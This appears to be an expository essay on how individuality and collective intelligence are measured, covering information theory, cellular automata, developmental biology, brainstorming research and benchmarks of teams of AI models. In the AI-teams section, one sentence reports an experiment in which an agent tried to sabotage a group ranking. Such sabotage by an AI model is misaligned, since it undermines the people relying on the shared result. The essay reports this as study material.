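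Suppose a ship can head only north or south. Let *S* be its present heading and *S*′ its heading an hour from now. The environment, *E*, is the direction the wind blows (also north or south) in the first three rows of the table, and whether there are rocks ahead in the last row. Each possibility is equally likely, and *S* and *E* are independent except in the third row.

| What the ship does | *A\** | *A* | *nC* |
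|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its course whatever the wind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drifts wherever the wind blows | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always has the wind behind it, and carries on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns round if there are rocks ahead, and otherwise carries on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the first two rows, the ship's future depends on its own past, and in the other it depends on its surroundings. In the third row, the ship's heading and the wind each predict the future perfectly, so an observer cannot tell which one determines it. This ambiguity is why there are two measures of self-reliance. *A\** attributes the ship's future to the ship, and *A* attributes it to the wind.

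In the last row, the ship's current heading alone doesn't help predict where it will be pointing in an hour, because there are rocks ahead half the time. Knowing whether there are rocks ahead doesn't help either without the current heading. The two together determine the new heading. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives it as the standard example of synergy. Synergy is information that several things carry only jointly, and the word does not imply that they perform better together.

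Krakauer and colleagues call *A\** "organismal" individuality and *A* "colonial" individuality. Microbes that constantly adjust to their surroundings are an example of colonial individuality. A high *nC* suggests something like a vortex in a fluid, kept going by temperature differences. The labels are less settled than the formulas. The 2014 version suggested that communities would have a high value of *A\** − *A*, but for the ship that avoids the rocks the difference is −1.

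None of these numbers measures intelligence. A ship that holds its course straight onto the rocks scores the maximum on both *A\** and *A*, while a ship that avoids them scores zero on *A\** and the same maximum on *A*. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive in any real sense. Their measures concern whether there is a unit that persists, which a unit can do for a long time with very little intelligence.

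### Where one unit ends and the next begins

In the ship example, the boundary of the system was given, but the visitors to another planet would have to find it. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and an environment. For 20 variables, that is more than a million.

*A\** and *A* can never fall when the system grows, so the highest score does not identify the right boundary. If two unrelated ships each hold their own course, their joint value of *A\** is 2 bits, twice that of either ship, and adding a third would make it 3. Krakauer and colleagues therefore say that finding exact boundaries would require some penalty for size. The environmental term, *nC*, is more helpful because it can fall as the system grows. If the system is only the helmsman, the navigator's orders come from outside and *nC* is high. Counting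 the navigator as part of the system lowers it.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) used a simulation called Tangled Nature, in which each species' success depends on which others are present, and offspring sometimes mutate into new species. They ran it 10,000 times for each mutation rate, with each run lasting 100,000 generations. They scored each group of species by how well its past populations predicted its future ones, then divided the score by the number of species in the group to account for size.

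At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher scores per species than single species did. The best size was five or six for rates up to 0.03, and three at 0.04. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no population lasted. Nobody had programmed the groups in, and no group reproduced as a whole, so this is fairly good evidence that the measure can identify units that a test based on reproduction would miss. But the best size depends on the penalty for larger groups, which here was dividing the score by the number of species. A harsher penalty would favour smaller groups.

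Informational and genetic tests can also disagree in the other direction. *Community First Theory* reports on populations of genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, whose cells came to differ in how closely their behaviour was coupled to that of others. The paper places these populations somewhere between a society and an organism, even though identical genes count towards being an organism on Gardner and Grafen's test.

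The results also depend on which variables researchers measure and how often. A crew's course may be predictable from hour to hour while its mood is not, and even the course will probably not be predictable from year to year. Krakauer and colleagues hope that searching many possible variables and time scales would reveal the right ones, but they leave the search method to future work.

### Predicting the whole without its parts

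A group's past might predict its future well, but looking at its members might predict it better. Daniels, Laubichler and Flack (Flack also worked on Krakauer's measure) therefore distinguish individuality, which links the past of the whole to its future, from what they call collectivity, the degree to which one can predict the whole without looking at its parts.

A committee of three votes yes or no every week, and each combination of votes is equally likely this week. In one version, next week's majority will be the same as this week's, so someone who knows the result learns nothing more about next week from seeing the individual votes. In another version, every member will vote next week the way the chair voted this week. The majority agrees with the chair three times in four, so the result provides only 0.19 bits of information about next week's decision, and seeing the individual votes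 adds the other 0.81. The first committee is therefore highly collective, and the second much less so.

When chance is involved, a collective can have the two properties to different degrees. Suppose next week's majority has a 90% chance of matching this week's, and the individual votes don't help predict the exceptions. The committee's past then provides only 0.53 bits of information about its future, so its individuality is moderate, but studying the members wouldn't improve the prediction.

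To call a group collective, Daniels, Laubichler and Flack also require that the properties of the whole derive from what the parts do, and that those properties have lawlike relations to one another, as body mass and metabolic rate do in mammals. Researchers should then test how much those relations change when something disturbs the parts. A committee that decides by tossing a coin fails the requirement of lawlike relations, and its members' opinions wouldn't help anyone predict its decisions either. Daniels, Laubichler and Flack have not yet given a formula for collectivity, so the earlier committee example is only one way to make the idea exact.

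This view is close to the claim that a party's earlier promises can explain its vote whoever its members are. But on this view collectivity can be partial, and the party doesn't have to believe anything. If the idea holds up, an individualist and a holist could settle some of their disputes by checking how much better they can predict what a group will do when they know its members.

### Splitting information into kinds

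The exclusive-or example involved a ship and its surroundings, but the same analysis applies to the members of a group. Researchers often say that a team of AI agents, or a person working with an AI system, is more than the sum of its parts, but they mean different things by it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, think the analysis could clear up this confusion. They propose that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters.

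The method, partial information decomposition, splits the information two members carry about an outcome into four parts: what only the first can supply, what only the second can supply, what either can supply (redundancy), and what is available only by combining the two (synergy). If two lookouts see the same rock, their reports are redundant, and the crew is still warned if one lookout falls asleep. If two officers each hold half of a code, and neither half reveals anything alone, the information is synergistic. It is also fragile, because losing either officer means losing all of it.

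The argument for separating these amounts is that simpler measures mix them together. In the ship example, *A* was 1 both when the ship ignored the wind and when it avoided the rocks, because *A* is the synergy plus what only the system carries. *A\** is the redundancy plus what only the system carries. Two groups can therefore have the same score for different reasons.

Mutual information does not determine the four amounts, because measuring what the first member carries, what the second carries, and what they carry together gives only three equations for four unknowns. The fourth equation has to come from a definition of redundancy, and there are several. A common one defines redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts that the members carry individually. This works well for the exclusive-or case, where each member alone carries nothing, so the redundancy is zero and the synergy is 1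 bit.

The common definition of redundancy works badly for two lookouts who watch opposite sides of a ship. Suppose the outcome is whether there is a rock to port and whether there is one to starboard, with all four combinations equally likely. Each lookout has 1 bit of information about the outcome, and together they have 2. The natural description is that each knows something the other does not. But under this definition, 1 bit is redundant, which leaves nothing that only one lookout knows, so the second bit has to be synergy.

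This is a problem for one of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas describe, which measures the synergistic information that two members' present states carry about their joint future. If two people who have never met each keep repeating their own last answer, yes or no, the calculation is the same as for the lookouts, and the test gives 1 bit of synergy between them. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with more than one definition of redundancy, but the older definition that came with the method gives the same result here.

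Another of their tests avoids this mistake. Let *V* be the state of the whole group, *V*′ its later state, and *X₁*, *X₂* and so on the states of the members. The score is

*Ψ* = *I*(*V*;*V*′) − [*I*(*X₁*;*V*′) + *I*(*X₂*;*V*′) + …]

For the two strangers, with *V* as the pair of answers, the score is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. But the test can miss synergy in groups with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts the same information once for every member who has it. Three people who always agree and never change their answer score 1 − 3 = −2. Riedl has applied such tests to groups of AI agents, where redundancy is a particular worry if the agents are copies of one model.

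The number of separate amounts grows so fast with group size that a full decomposition is infeasible in practice for six or more members, so researchers usually study pairs or triplets. They also need a lot of data, because small samples make unrelated things look related. If someone throws two ten-sided dice 100 times, the mutual information calculated from the results will average about 0.7 bits, although the true value is zero. Researchers can shuffle the data to estimate how much apparent information arises by chance, and subtract that. A decomposition is most convincing when the groups are small, the records are long, and the result holds under different definitions.

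### Individuals that split

Krakauer's measure tracks a fixed set of variables from one moment to the next, so it is hard to apply to things that move, divide or replace their parts. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) deals with such cases in cellular automata, grids of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. The AI model Claude wrote most of the paper, including its definitions and proofs.

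A measure based only on observed information can't show whether exact copies are connected. Suppose two ships carry identical logbooks. The logs may be independent copies, or the second ship may copy its log from the first every night. These arrangements look the same until someone changes an entry in the first log and checks whether the change appears in the second. Doubrovinski proves the general point with two automata that behave identically when left alone, but only in one does a change to the first copy reach the second.

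One also has to know how much of a change arrives elsewhere, not just whether it has some effect there. Even if the same interventions make a difference at the same places in two patterns, one pattern may pass on every detail of a change while the other reduces each cell's change to a single bit.

Doubrovinski therefore follows lineages. A lineage is a series of regions, one for each step, whose content changes only a little from one step to the next. If somebody changes one of the regions, the change carries over to the later ones. Two lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them. "A little" requires a threshold, so a split into separate individuals may appear at some thresholds and not at others. The range of thresholds at which the split appears measures how definite it is.

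The main example is the parity rule, under which a cell on a square grid turns black if an odd number of its four neighbours are black, and white otherwise. A single black cell on a white grid becomes four black cells after one step. Doubrovinski proves that a pattern 100 cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step 100, and that these are exact copies of the pattern at step 128 and at every later power of two. There is no more reason to call one of the four the original than any other. The split appears across a range of thresholds about 10,000 bits wide, which is the most information the pattern can hold.

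A similar analysis applies to the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace its planks one by one, and someone stores the old planks and later builds a second ship from them. At first, a change to any part of the ship would show up in one or both of the later ships, so there is one individual. Later, a change to the stored planks affects only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the repaired hull affects only the repaired ship. There are now two individuals with a common ancestor, and on this account there is no further fact about which is the real ship. A committee that splits into two, each with half of the old members and a copy of the minutes, could be in the same position.

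The account is less successful at identifying the natural size of an individual. Under the parity rule, half of a pattern splits and travels in the same way as the whole pattern, and so does any larger region that contains it. Doubrovinski proves that a test based on how well a region is insulated from its surroundings can't favour one region over another of the same shape. Such a test could pick out natural units only under a rule with boundaries, and Doubrovinski suggests self-repairing membranes. Nobody has yet constructed a rule in which such membranes provably mark out the individuals.

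## The view that all intelligence is collective

Falandays and colleagues argue that all intelligence is collective. Citing Krakauer's work, they reason that if it is hard to say where one individual ends and the next begins, it is also unclear what "individual intelligence" belongs to. There seems to be a group at work at every level. A psychologist might say that a navigator found a clever route, while a neuroscientist might credit several regions of the navigator's brain, each made up of millions of neurons that affect one another.

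They explain the intelligent behaviour of ant colonies, animal bodies, brains, small groups of people, cultures and evolution by the communication, cooperation and competition among their parts. They then ask what is left for the term "individual intelligence" to describe if interaction explains intelligence in every case.

These systems have little else in common, so the requirements for collective intelligence have to be abstract. A group of individuals must interact in a way that leads the group to organise itself, and the resulting behaviour must be adaptive for the group. The members don't have to be related, or even friendly. Some locusts may march together because each is trying to eat the one in front and escape the one behind, but the swarm still reaches better feeding grounds.

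The view that all intelligence is collective is close to the view that interaction makes a collective, but it applies much more widely. Falandays and colleagues think a brain differs from a shoal of fish mainly in how much its parts depend on one another. They put the human brain at one end of that scale, as a collective whose parts have become exceptionally interdependent.

Culture is the weakest of their cases. They point out that even people who teach themselves the guitar rely on the woodworking traditions that produced it. But a ship's crew also relies on whoever drew its charts, and a chartmaker who died a century ago is not a member of the crew. Everyone's intelligence depends partly on other people's work, but that doesn't mean a group is doing the thinking.

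### Whether a brain is a collective

The brain matters most to the argument because it is what people usually have in mind when they talk about individual intelligence. A sceptic might accept that brains evolved from loose groups of cells but argue that at some point they became single units that work like computers.

Falandays and colleagues reply that neurons still compete. A young brain produces more neurons than it needs, then prunes them according to how well they compete for input. Competition also helps determine what an adult sees. When someone looks at a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, separate populations of neurons support each interpretation and compete until one wins, much as two groups of honeybee scouts do when choosing a nest.

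Brain regions also form temporary networks, some within milliseconds and others over minutes of practice. A central executive could not choose the right regions for a task unless it already understood the task, and its own intelligence would then need explaining. Neurons can organise themselves outside a brain too. Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew rodent and human brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong, so that some cells received signals about the ball and others moved the paddles. The cells' play improved after as little as five minutes.

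The last piece of evidence is an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues (2017) on rodents that had mastered a T-shaped maze. Over several days, what cells in a brain area involved in navigation responded to changed a great deal, yet the animals ran the maze as well as before. If an executive read neurons as symbols, it would have to keep relearning what they meant.

This is a good case against a little executive in the head, but we can think a navigator is intelligent without thinking that any part of the navigator's brain is in charge. The maze experiment may even support our ordinary practice of attributing intelligence to individuals. The animal kept its skill while its cells changed what they did, so it makes more sense to attribute the skill to the animal than to any particular set of cells.

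### Cells that build a body

The biologist Michael Levin (not the Levin who wrote with Leonard) has reached a similar view by studying how bodies grow and heal. In *Collective intelligence*, McMillen and Levin (2024) use the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. A dog shows this ability when it goes round a fence to get its dinner, whereas a magnet moving towards another magnet stops if something is in the way.

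The goal can also be a shape. Levin and several collaborators think of a growing body as moving through a space of possible shapes toward the normal adult one. In one experiment, researchers scrambled the positions of the facial organs in frog tadpoles. As the tadpoles grew up, the organs moved along unusual paths and still produced a normal frog's face.

Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, give another example from newts. About eight cells normally work together to form a kidney tubule. If the cells are unusually large, fewer of them form a tubule of the same width, and if they are larger still, a single cell does it by bending round on itself. This fits James's definition very well. But it is a slightly awkward example of collective intelligence, because in the extreme case one cell does the job alone. Levin would answer that a cell is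 itself a collective of molecular networks.

Communication between cells can also determine how many bodies form. A bird embryo at an early stage is a sheet of thousands of cells that normally grows into one animal. If an experimenter scratches the sheet, the separated patches can't detect one another until the scratches heal, and each may start its own embryo. The result can be conjoined twins or triplets, although the genes haven't changed.

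McMillen and Levin argue that joining a group widens a cell's "perceptual field", the region of space and time in which it can look for ways to reach a goal. Part of their evidence comes from the neural crest, a population of cells that migrates through an embryo and helps to form the face and nerves. When researchers move a single cell to a different position along the body, it takes on the gene activity of its new neighbours, but a group of cells moved together keeps its original activity. McMillen and Levin interpret this as the group having a longer memory than the single cell.

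A simpler explanation is that each cell just copies its neighbours. A cell that moves alone has only cells of other kinds to copy, while a cell in the middle of a transplanted group is still surrounded by its own kind. Similarly, a family that emigrates may keep speaking its old language at home, while a lone emigrant would gradually lose it. The group does remember something its members would forget alone, but no cell needs to perceive anything beyond its neighbours.

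### Worms with two heads

Planarian flatworms provide better evidence that cells use information from far away. A planarian can regrow its whole body from a small piece. If someone cuts one in half, the cells just behind the cut build a head and those just in front of it build a tail. These cells were neighbours before the cut, so their position in the old body can't have determined which they build. They need information from the rest of their own piece.

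Some of that information is electrical. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and a cell is "depolarised" when that voltage is weaker than usual. McMillen and Levin describe experiments that used drugs to change the pattern of voltages in a piece of worm and fluorescent dyes to see the result.

| Treatment | Depolarised regions that form heads | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | One end | 1 |
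| SCH28080, which blocks a pump that moves protons | None | 0 |
| Ivermectin, which opens channels for chloride | Both ends | 2 |

Heads seem to form wherever depolarisation is greatest compared with the rest of the piece, rather than wherever a cell's voltage passes some threshold. The middle of a two-headed worm had the same voltage that produces a head in an untreated worm, but the ends were even more depolarised, and no head grew in the middle. A cell's own voltage is therefore not enough to determine whether it helps to build a head.

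Watson and Levin also report that the change outlasts the temporary treatment. Pieces of a two-headed worm grow into two-headed worms again, even though their genomes are normal. Another electrical treatment restores the usual single head. So the worm stores some information about its target shape outside its genes, and researchers can change that information.

Another kind of electrical disruption makes the outcome random, so two pieces of the same worm may end up with different numbers of heads. But researchers never see a region in which some cells are making a head and others a tail.

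In tadpoles, disturbing a small population of "instructor" cells can make pigment cells multiply and spread as they do in melanoma. A treatment might have this effect in 70% of tadpoles, but in each tadpole either all the pigment cells change this way or none do. If 20 pigment cells each had an independent 70% chance of changing, all 20 would change in fewer than one tadpole in a thousand (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). The cells' fates are clearly linked, but their agreement doesn't show how. They might all be responding to the same signal rather than coordinating with one another.

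A computer model of the signalling later predicted that a combination of two drugs and an altered gene would stop the cells from all responding the same way. The combination produced the first partly converted tadpoles in almost a decade of experiments. This is strong support for the model, though it is still compatible with the instructor cells largely determining the outcome.

### Whether the parts are agents

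Levin (2022) argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that all known minds are collective intelligences because they all consist of parts, and that in living things the parts are themselves agents. The second claim needs its own evidence, because parts can interact without having goals, as the parts of an engine do.

The slime mould *Physarum* shows how far interaction can go without agents. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, and in a maze with food at two points it finds a short route between them. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, a paper that Levin co-wrote, explain this by how fluid flows through the tubes. Pushing a flow *Q* through a tube of length *L* costs

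½ (*L*/*D*) *Q*²

where *D* measures how easily fluid passes through. The flow divides among the tubes in whatever way makes the total cost smallest.

Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the food, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. If a share *q* of the flow takes the short tube, the energy needed to drive the flow is proportional to *q*² + 2(1 − *q*)². This is smallest when *q* = 2(1 − *q*), so two-thirds of the flow takes the short tube. Tubes that carry more fluid grow wider and then carry even more, while the long tube shrinks.

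This is a good solution, but no tube is trying to find food. Solé and colleagues also attribute part of the solution to the maze, whose walls rule out most routes. If every interacting part counted as a member of the collective, the walls would be members too.

Neurons are harder to classify. Watson and Levin call them "unintelligent components" when explaining how brains work, but elsewhere they argue that cells in general have some agency. If neurons are unintelligent, a brain's intelligence arises from parts that have none, and "individual intelligence" seems a reasonable name for it. If neurons are intelligent, their intelligence must also be collective, and so must the intelligence of their parts. This can't go on forever, so some intelligence must come from parts that aren't intelligent.

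Levin can answer that agency comes in degrees, with a cell pursuing a few simple goals and a network of molecules even fewer. That is coherent, but the members of the most basic collectives would then hardly be agents at all. If "group" means two or more agents, it is doubtful that these collectives are groups.

Some sceptics doubt that even whole organisms think if they lack neurons. According to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Loy and colleagues argue that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in such organisms is remotely like what cognitive scientists study. McMillen and Levin reply that brains also follow the laws of chemistry, so a chemical explanation of a system's behaviour can't rule out intelligence. They propose that researchers take the idea of intelligent tissue seriously if it helps them to predict tissue, control it and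 make new discoveries. They don't claim that tissue has experiences or anything like human abilities.

The flatworm experiments do fairly well by this standard. Watson and Levin say their approach predicted that researchers would be able to read and rewrite a body's target shape without changing its genes, and researchers can do this in planarian flatworms. But someone who thought of the worm as an electrical circuit with several stable states might have tried the same experiments. The experiments' success is better evidence that the worm stores its target shape electrically than that its cells are agents.

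### What the word still distinguishes

If every mind is a collective, calling a committee a collective no longer tells us how it differs from a person. Falandays and colleagues reply that their claim is pragmatic, not a strong claim about what exists. They accept talk of individual intelligence when it is useful, and they don't think all collectives are the same. Collectives can differ in size, in how quickly information travels, in the variety of their tasks, and in how long their members resist consensus, among other things.

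This reply is sensible, but it weakens the argument by elimination. If talk of individual intelligence is sometimes useful, it presumably describes something, and that can be the intelligence of one person, however that person's brain produces it. We keep separate records for solo swimmers and relay teams, even though both move through the water by contracting muscles.

Levin's own work gives a reason to keep the distinction. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, some cells press the lever and others, in the gut, absorb the food. Watson and Levin point out that no cell has the whole experience, so only the rat can connect the lever with the food. They also observe that the more intelligent a collective is, the less it looks like one, because its parts act so consistently in the interest of the whole. On this account, individuals are real, and a certain kind of organisation makes them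 so. Rovane also thinks that unity has to be achieved, but by reflecting on one's reasons rather than by connecting cells.

Watson and Levin conclude that individual and collective intelligence are, "at a minimum", on a continuum. Two things on a continuum can still be very different, and real systems need not be spread evenly along it. Solé and colleagues, who also treat cognition as a matter of degree, find that known systems form clusters with large gaps between them. They place systems by relative complexity, not exact measurements, so the size of the gaps doesn't mean much.

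Small changes in how parts are connected can also affect whether a system can do a task at all. Suppose a dinghy stays level only when exactly one of its two sailors sits on the port side. Let *x* be 1 if the first sailor sits on the port side and 0 otherwise, and define *y* the same way for the second. A simple artificial neuron multiplies *x* and *y* by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*. Can it fire exactly when the dinghy is level?

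It can't. For the neuron to fire when only one sailor is to port, *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. For it to stay silent when neither is, *t* must be at least 0. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the neuron also fires when both sailors are to port and the dinghy is tipping over.

Adding one more neuron solves the problem. It fires only when both sailors are to port, and its signal feeds into the first neuron with a weight of −2. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, the first neuron's total is now 1 when exactly one sailor is to port and 0 otherwise. Watson and Levin think this kind of structure is important for collective intelligence because it lets a system represent cases where one member's best action depends on what another is doing. They accept that connection is necessary for cognition but not sufficient. "Interaction among parts" describes both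 networks, but only the one with the extra neuron can detect whether the dinghy is level.

Dropping the contrast between groups and individuals would also make some practical questions harder to ask. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues (2025) attribute groups' sometimes better performance to their greater resources, such as more senses and more memory. But groups also have to deal with problems of coordination and cooperation. A captain deciding whether to take on another lookout has to weigh the extra pair of eyes against the work of feeding and coordinating with another person, and knowing that each lookout is already a collective of cells wouldn't help with that decision.

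### Fixed and changing neighbours

A brain also differs from an ant colony in that its neurons keep roughly the same neighbours, whereas two ants may meet once and never again. Werfel (2026) argues in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence* that this difference makes the two kinds of system compute and learn in fundamentally different ways.

A network with fixed connections can learn by changing the strengths of those connections. In the simplest version, called Hebbian learning, the connection between two neurons grows stronger whenever both are active at once. Activity in one then makes activity in the other more likely, so part of a familiar pattern can bring back the rest. This works only if the same two neurons stay connected. Strengthening the link between two ants would have no later effect if they never met again.

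According to Werfel, groups of mobile units learn in other ways. The individuals can change, form temporary structures, or alter their surroundings. For example, an ant that finds food can leave a scent trail for ants it has never met. The trail stores some of the colony's information on the ground, where rain can wash it away.

Moving around has advantages too. For certain tasks, a mobile group can perform as well as a fixed one with far fewer units, presumably because one robot can inspect many places while a fixed sensor sees only one. Mobile units can also stop for a while or move in predictable ways, which gives them some of the benefits of fixed connections and lets them do more complex computations. Werfel matches the ways mobile groups learn to counterparts in fixed networks, and thinks researchers studying either kind of system could borrow from the other. Falandays and colleagues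 hope for the same kind of exchange, but Werfel's comparison shows more clearly what would have to change in the borrowed ideas.

This distinction doesn't match the usual one between individuals and collectives. *Liquid brains, solid brains*, which introduced a collection of research on the subject, uses "liquid" for systems without stable connections. These include immune systems as well as ant and termite colonies, so a human body contains both a solid brain and a liquid one. A committee that has met for years with the same members has stable connections between them, which makes it more like a solid brain than an immune system is.

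We also cannot tell from the claim that all intelligence is collective which kind of system we are dealing with, although this matters a good deal in practice. Shuffling the ants along a trail would probably not stop the colony from finding the food, whereas shuffling the connections in a brain would erase almost all of its memories.

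## Which individual a group should be compared with

A group could be judged against at least five measures of individual performance, and it can easily beat some and lose to others.

Suppose four people work alone on the same long set of problems and solve 60%, 70%, 75% and 80% of them. They then work together on an equally hard set and solve 78%. The group does better than its members' average of 71.25%, but slightly worse than its best member.

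We could also compare the group with the same four people working separately, with their answers pooled. Psychologists call this a nominal group. If the four people's successes are independent, all of them fail on 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.006 of the problems, so at least one is right on 99.4%. A nominal group would reach that score if someone could always recognise a right answer. If its members have to vote, they get 80.2% on yes-or-no questions, with a coin toss to settle ties. On open questions they would get about 94.5% if no two people ever gave the same wrong answer, because any two matching answers would then be right.

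Assuming independence favors the group, because hard problems tend to be hard for everyone. At the other extreme, the best member might solve every problem that any other member can. At least one person is then right on only 80% of the problems, which is the best member's own score, so pooling can't improve on it.

Szuba (1999), in *A formal definition of the phenomenon of collective intelligence*, proposed a counterpart of IQ for groups. Szuba compares working together with working without interaction, and one way to apply this comparison is to count the problems solved. If every problem takes an hour, however many people work on it, the group solves 78 problems in 100 hours. In the same time, the four people working on separate problems would solve 60 + 70 + 75 + 80 = 285. Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Problem Solving*, instead paraphrase Szuba as requiring that interaction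 enable the group to solve new or more complex problems. On that reading, the group might pass by solving a single problem that no member could solve alone, and we can't tell from a score of 78% whether it did.

The remaining candidate is one agent with the same total resources as the group, such as one person who gets four hours for each problem. We would have to test that person, because we can't tell from the other scores how much the extra time would help.

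| Comparison | What the group's 78% has to beat | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 71.25% | Is the group a better bet than a member picked at random? |
| Best member | 80% | Should the others leave the work to their best member? |
| Same members apart, answers pooled | 80.2% to 99.4% if successes are independent, depending on how they pool | Does talking to one another help? |
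| Sum of what the members solve alone | 285 problems, against the group's 78 | Should they divide the problems among themselves? |
| One agent with the same total resources | Needs a separate test | Would the same time or money do more if one agent had it all? |

The c factor needs none of these baselines, because it compares groups with other groups.

### Better than the average member

Beating the average member is usually the easiest of these tests. For numerical estimates, the error of the mean guess is never larger than the guessers' average error, so a group can pass even if its members never meet. Carletti and colleagues nevertheless define collective intelligence as the group's success rate minus the average member's, which is 6.75 percentage points in the example.

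In their model, the measure depends on how difficult the task is. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 on each of several topics, and can do a task only if they reach its difficulty on every topic. The group can draw on whoever knows most about each topic. Suppose there are five people, three topics and a difficulty of 0.5, and, for simplicity, that all levels of knowledge are equally likely. One person succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. The group fails on a topic only if all five people fall short, which happens one time in 32, so it succeeds on all three topics 91% of the time. The difference is 78 percentage points. It falls to 27 points at a difficulty of 0.1, where most people can do the task alone, and to about one point at 0.95, where the group nearly always fails too.

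The difference can't be negative in this model, because the members communicate perfectly and always use the best knowledge available. Real groups, however, can do worse than their average member. The measure also gives five experts who could each do the task alone a score of zero. That makes sense as a measure of what they gain by working together, but it would be strange to conclude that they are a less intelligent group than five novices who need one another.

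### Better than the best member

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the stricter requirement as an inequality:

*g*(*f₁*, …, *fₙ*, *I*) > max *fᵢ*(*x*)

Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is how well member *i* does alone on task *x*, *I* is the way the members interact, and *g* is how well the group does. The four people in the example fail this standard, because 78 is less than 80. Li and colleagues applied it to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

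Human groups sometimes match or beat the best of an equal number of people working alone. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and several collaborators gave people a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in random order. On each trial, the solvers chose a sum such as A + D, received the answer in letters, and guessed what one letter stood for. They tried to break the whole code in as few trials as possible. Groups of four needed fewer trials than the best of four individuals. In later experiments, groups of three and five also beat the best of an equal number of individuals, while pairs only matched the better of two.

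The task suits groups because when one member has a good idea, the others can easily check it. For example, someone may notice that the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, and suggest asking for the sum of all ten letters. The answer is then two letters, which must stand for 4 and 5. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research on human teams in similar terms. Teams can match or beat their best member when they can tell who the expert is and can demonstrate that an answer is right. When they don't know who the expert is, they usually beat only their average member.

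Laughlin's "best individual" was the best of four people outside the group. Picking the best person after the test also favours the individuals, because the top scorer is often partly lucky. If four equally able people each have a 75% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, each can expect to score 7.5, but the highest of their four scores will average 8.8. Laughlin's groups won despite this handicap. A group that loses narrowly to its best member, such as by 78 to 80, may have lost only because that member was lucky, especially on a short test.

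Pappu and colleagues put four different AI models in a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds, and took a majority vote. They used 100 questions from each of five standard tests.

| Test | Team | Best single model | At least one model right | Team told who the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 78% | 88.8% | 83% |
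| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 52% | 62.3% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 29% | 47.5% | 36% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 73.5% | 79% | 75% |

The paper reports that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures compare the team with the share of questions that at least one model got right. To reach that score, a team would have to rely on the right model for every question. The team scored clearly below the best single model only in mathematics. On the other tests it trailed by two points or less, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions.

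The last column shows the results when Pappu and colleagues told the team which model had the most expertise on each question. With this hint, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but the comparison isn't fair because no model working alone had that information.

The teams did much worse on a ranking task. Four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one of them had all the expert information. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's. In the transcripts, agents compromised, for example by moving a heating unit up to eighth place after the expert had explained why it was unnecessary. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also seemed to limit the damage when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking. These experiments used Claude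 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now well behind the best, so teams of newer models may make better use of an expert's knowledge.

### Talking compared with working apart

Research on brainstorming shows how much the baseline can matter. In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested this in 1958 with groups of four and with people working alone. They then combined the lists of those who had worked alone into "nominal" groups of four. The real groups had about twice as many ideas as a single person, but the nominal groups had nearly twice as many as the real ones, even after the researchers removed duplicates.

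In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found much of the reason why people who brainstorm together have fewer ideas than a nominal group, whose members work alone and pool their ideas. Only one person in a conversation can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas or stop looking for new ones while they wait. People who sat in separate rooms but still had to take turns also had far fewer ideas. However, counting ideas favors the nominal group, because its members never have to agree on which idea to use.

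The counterpart for AI is to ask one model the same question several times, without letting it see its earlier answers, and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine published studies of AI teams. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of these it was no longer ahead when compared with a pool of separate attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical to begin with, so this proportion may not hold for research on AI teams in general. In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single attempt was right 67% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%.

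A vote among five answers also costs much less than a debate among five agents, who have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would cost as much as the debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

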